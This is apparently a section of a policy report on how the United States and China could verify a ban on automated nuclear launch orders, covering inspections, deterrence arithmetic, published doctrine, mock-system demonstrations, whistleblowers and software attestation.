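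Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking case. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office because it hid weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

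A nuclear command network resembles those palaces because a forbidden program would be in the same place as the secrets that keep the leadership alive and able to retaliate. An attacker could also use a list of all the routes for a launch order to work out which links to cut. China could therefore refuse an inspection even if it were keeping its promise completely, so the United States would learn very little from a refusal.

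States have often avoided the problem by limiting only what they could watch without the other side's help. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open where spies could see them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. Satellites later let the United States and the Soviet Union limit missiles in fixed silos without inspections.

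The INF Treaty needed inspections because the missiles it banned were small and mobile. The United States first proposed visits "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed far less access. At one Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others. Inspectors could miss some violations this way, but both governments thought they would catch enough.

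Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that combining monitoring with security is harder for countries with small arsenals. An enemy that learned how to cut off a few dozen launchers might disarm a small nuclear power, but not the United States. China, with the smaller arsenal, therefore has more to lose than the United States if an inspector leaks information.

### How likely detection has to be

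Monitoring can be enough to deter cheating even if it misses most violations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 10 if it breaks the rule undetected, loses 40 if its rival finds out, and neither gains nor loses if it keeps the rule. If the chance of detection is p, the expected result of cheating is 10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p, or 10 − 50p. This falls below zero, making cheating worse than keeping the rule, once p exceeds 10/50, or 20%.

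The threshold changes with the stakes.

| Gain if undetected | Loss if detected | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 40 | about 2% |
| 100 | 40 | about 71% |

In the second row, the rival discovers the violation but does little about it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government has often responded this way because officials wanted to protect the agreement. If other governments expect this response, better inspection alone will not be enough to deter violations.

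The third row is probably closest to peacetime. Leaders don't want a machine to launch their missiles, so they would gain almost nothing from cheating, and a very small risk of exposure should deter them. The fourth row shows what might happen in a severe crisis, when a government expects an attack on its capital and starts to see an automatic launch system as valuable. Monitoring that had been more than sufficient for years would then be far too weak to deter cheating.

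Time normally helps the monitoring side. If a secret missile factory has to run for five years and a rival has a 5% chance of finding it each year, the total chance is about 23%, which is enough in the first row. But a government could write a forbidden launch program in advance, store it elsewhere and install it on the first day of a crisis. The rival would then have only hours to detect it on the network. Coe and Vaynman find more generally that the faster cheating can succeed, the closer the monitoring has to be.

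The calculation also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state. That is a fair simplification for missiles, but experts could disagree in good faith about whether software that chooses a route for a message is "transmitting" an order.

### Why a host may refuse the access that yields 20%

Suppose the agreement is worth 6 to the host, because it values its rival's restraint. The figures for access below are also invented.

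| What the host allows | Chance of detection | Harm to the host's security |
|---|---|---|
| A tour of one command post | 2% | 1 |
| One reading of the code, at a place the host chooses | 8% | 4 |
| Surprise visits, with code, activity logs and a map of the network | 25% | 15 |

The host would accept either of the first two arrangements, but neither reaches 20%. The third does, but it would leave the host worse off by 9 than having no agreement, so honest and dishonest hosts alike would refuse it.

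Unlike more diplomacy, a better instrument might change these numbers. If a device could reach 25% while causing harm of only 3, both sides would gain. The sensor at the missile factory did roughly this.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that would report only whether the host was complying. Both sides would have to trust that monitor with secrets that many of their own generals don't know. A Chinese official would have reason to refuse such a monitor, given how the CIA used the Iraq inspections.

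### Why AI is a hard case, and why states wait

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two factors to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because an inspector of something used everywhere will see many unrelated secrets.

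Vaynman and Volpe survey 24 technologies. Long-range missiles are now easy to distinguish from civilian technology and have few uses, which suits arms control. Nuclear energy and nuclear weapons programmes look alike in their early stages, but nuclear plants are separate from most other activities, so states could accept intrusive inspections. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian technology and are widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", where almost every attempt at an agreement has failed, and they expect AI to fall into it.

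Nuclear command does not fit the scheme exactly. The survey leaves out technologies that only support weapons, such as communications. A program that only passes on launch orders also has a single narrow use, which ought to make it safer to inspect. But inspection is still dangerous because the same rooms and cables may carry other military secrets. Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon's strategy for a joint command network includes linking it with nuclear command, so this problem is likely to grow in the United States. An inspector checking the nuclear part might then learn how the whole force communicates.

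For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behaviour instead of capabilities, as in the agreements on ships at sea. They admit that a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That delay is tolerable when a drone flies too close to a ship. With an automatic launch order, the launch itself might be the first behaviour anyone could observe.

Governments could in theory agree on limits before they build anything they want to hide. Justin Key Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied why they seldom do. Perry World House cites his article *The Opacity Trap* (2026) on governments' wish to stay flexible while a technology is new. His working paper *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026) proposes a mechanism. A country that leads in a technology keeps it secret so that others can't copy it. But when every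 country does this, the leader can't tell how fast its rivals are catching up. By the time it knows, most such technologies are close to deployment or already in service, and the leader can no longer win the race.

Early restraint therefore appeals mainly to the rare government that suspects its lead will be short. Canfil tests the argument on weapons that would alter the weather, systems for launching missiles from the deep sea, and a collection of agreements since 1850.

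A ban on automatic launch is easier than this theory suggests, because neither country seems to want the lead in such a system. The theory applies better to AI for warning and advice. American commanders hope AI will let them decide faster than their enemies, and they have little reason to trade away an advantage before they know how large it is.

### Published doctrine and law

If inspectors can't enter the network, a government can offer other evidence. The easiest to provide is a published rule, such as the American promise of 2022 and the law that followed it. Such a rule shows what the government has told its officers to do and reveals almost nothing to an attacker.

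A published rule is easy to get round. A president can sign a secret exception, or officials can stretch the meaning of "human control", which SIPRI notes has no definition shared among states. A published rule is better evidence in a country where legislators and journalists can ask officials awkward questions about it. Chinese officials would face fewer such questions, so China would learn more from an exchange of texts than the United States would.

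### Descriptions of launch procedures

A government could describe who does what between the leader's decision and the launch. The description would show where a person has to act, how many people must agree, and whether the process stops if one of them is absent.

Some of this is already public in the United States. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the armed forces annually test the airborne system for launching land-based missiles and simulate Minuteman launches twice a year. The results stay classified, which is understandable because a detailed timetable would show an enemy how many minutes the process takes and which few officers it depends on.

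The obvious way to cheat is to describe the peacetime procedure and leave out the wartime one. In the late 1980s, a Soviet general could have accurately told American visitors how crews launched missiles on an order from Moscow, but not mentioned Perimeter, the wartime system.

### Shared testing standards

The two countries could also tell each other how they test AI before using it in or around nuclear command. They might compare how they measure error rates, what they do when a program receives data unlike its training data, and how they confirm that it stops when an operator tells it to. Perry World House thinks commercial AI makes this easier, because companies have already published some of their testing practices and governments can refer to these without describing a secret programme.

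There may be less to exchange than this implies. The American instruction that the Nautilus Institute examined has no measures for the reliability of AI, and the contents of newer tests are not publicly known.

Governments can share their testing methods fairly safely, but not their results, because a table showing that a program fails when two radars disagree would help an attacker. A government could also test one version and install another. Shared standards are therefore poor evidence that anyone is keeping a promise. They could still prevent accidents, because each country has its own reasons to want software that works, whether for warning, advice or launch orders. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* makes a related case for starting with confidence-building measures during the longer process of negotiating a treaty.

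### Demonstrations on mock systems

A host country could build a copy of part of its command system, fill it with invented codes and let foreign experts try to send an order without a human. If the experts failed, they would have learned that the design can require a person.

The test would be more convincing if the human step were physical. Suppose an order can't leave the building until two officers turn keys that close an electrical circuit. An inspector can see the switch and trace the wire, and no software update can close the circuit. A rule requiring such a switch would be easier to check than a rule against AI, because it is easier to confirm that a switch is present than to prove that AI is absent.

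The real system might not match the copy, or it might have a second route around the switch. Visitors could reduce the first risk by choosing at random which of several identical switches to take apart and which the host must install. Ruling out a second route would require a map of the network, which the host won't provide. The copy would also have to be realistic to prove much, and a realistic copy would reveal how the host's engineers think.

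### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Spies and defectors have the advantage of not needing the host country's consent. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, and outsiders uncovered it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say that success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Suppose, for example, that each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of revealing the secret in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% with 10 people and about 22% with 50, which is just above the threshold in the first example.

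An automatic launch system would need programmers, communications engineers and officers to maintain it, so 50 people is a plausible guess. But the state would choose them for their loyalty and watch them closely, and they would know the penalty for talking. The state could also tell most of them that they were working on something else.

Even good intelligence may be hard to use. If only six people knew about the program, an accusation would put the American source among them in immediate danger. The United States might stay silent to protect that person, and China would then face no consequences for the violation. China could also give false information to a suspected spy to see what the Americans do with it.

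Still, defectors are probably the most likely to expose a violation. In peacetime, when leaders have little to gain from cheating, even a modest fear of exposure may deter them.

### Confirming what software runs

Engineers have proposed ways to check a computer without revealing what is on it. In one common technique, a chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of a program as it starts and signs that fingerprint with a key built into the hardware. If anyone changes the program, the fingerprint changes. An inspector who knew the fingerprint of an approved program could confirm that a particular computer was running that program, without reading the code again.

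Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to checking rules on AI. Chips could record their own activity, devices could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the electricity the chips use. The other three approaches rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in these checks, although the technical methods could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress.

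Their proposals cover thousands of advanced chips running for months, as in the training of the largest models. Baker argued in 2023 that the whole problem might become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). This approach is promising for the largest commercial models, but it would miss software that passes on a launch order when certain conditions are met. Such software could run on one ordinary computer, and its electricity use would not reveal it.

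Other proposals deal with the code itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that would read an organisation's code and report only apparent violations, so that human inspectors would not see the rest. In principle, this is the software equivalent of the sensor at the missile factory. But outsiders would have to be sure that the reviewer saw all the code every time and that nobody had tampered with the reviewer or found a way to fool it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers letting inspectors see the code briefly, recording how the chips behave while it runs, and then watching for changes in that behaviour. Researchers have sorted programs by chip behaviour before, but not when the owner was trying to deceive them.

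Nuclear command systems are harder to monitor than commercial data centres. A device that reports to a foreign government needs an outside connection, which an enemy might use to break in. Commanders are unlikely to accept foreign hardware on the network that carries launch orders. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require AI chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot verify them, but a government that switched off its launch network after a failed check would lose its ability to retaliate.

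Even if the host accepted all this, a fingerprint would show only what one declared computer was running, and the forbidden program could be on another.

### Does AI change too fast for agreements?

Some specialists doubt that any such arrangement could last. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, write that nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI may advance beyond the terms of an agreement before negotiators finish it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

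Perry World House replied in November 2026 that this obstacle is real but often overstated. In its view, how fast armed forces can absorb AI matters more than how fast companies improve it. Forces have to fit a new tool into training, doctrine and routines, which takes years, so an agreement reached now would not be out of date within months.

The American nuclear command system supports this reply. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the Precipice* (2026) reports that responsibility for buying equipment for the system's modernisation is split among many offices, and that parts of the system are still moving from analogue to digital technology. The Air Force may take as long to replace one terminal as an AI company takes to release several models.

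*Trust by Design?* (2025) finds that military adoption of AI is outpacing governance. This can be true even if armies adopt AI more slowly than technology companies, because diplomacy is slower still. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons took twelve years to agree to continue their work, while drones in Ukraine changed a great deal in much less time.

The reply from Perry World House may also weaken as modernisation succeeds. Much of the delay comes from replacing old hardware. Once the new digital equipment is in place, engineers can change what it does with an update, and they will be slowed mainly by the habits that Perry World House relies on. Those habits are strong in nuclear forces, where a mistake could be catastrophic, but a frightened government might override them.

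Canfil's *System Shocks*, however, found that only some of the inventions that change warfare also disrupt agreements. A rule's wording affects whether it lasts. A rule that limited the size of AI models could be obsolete in a year, while a rule that a person must start every launch order would mean the same thing whatever the software. Checks on that second rule would not last as long. If inspectors had approved a program by its fingerprint, the next routine update would change the fingerprint, and they would have to examine the program again.
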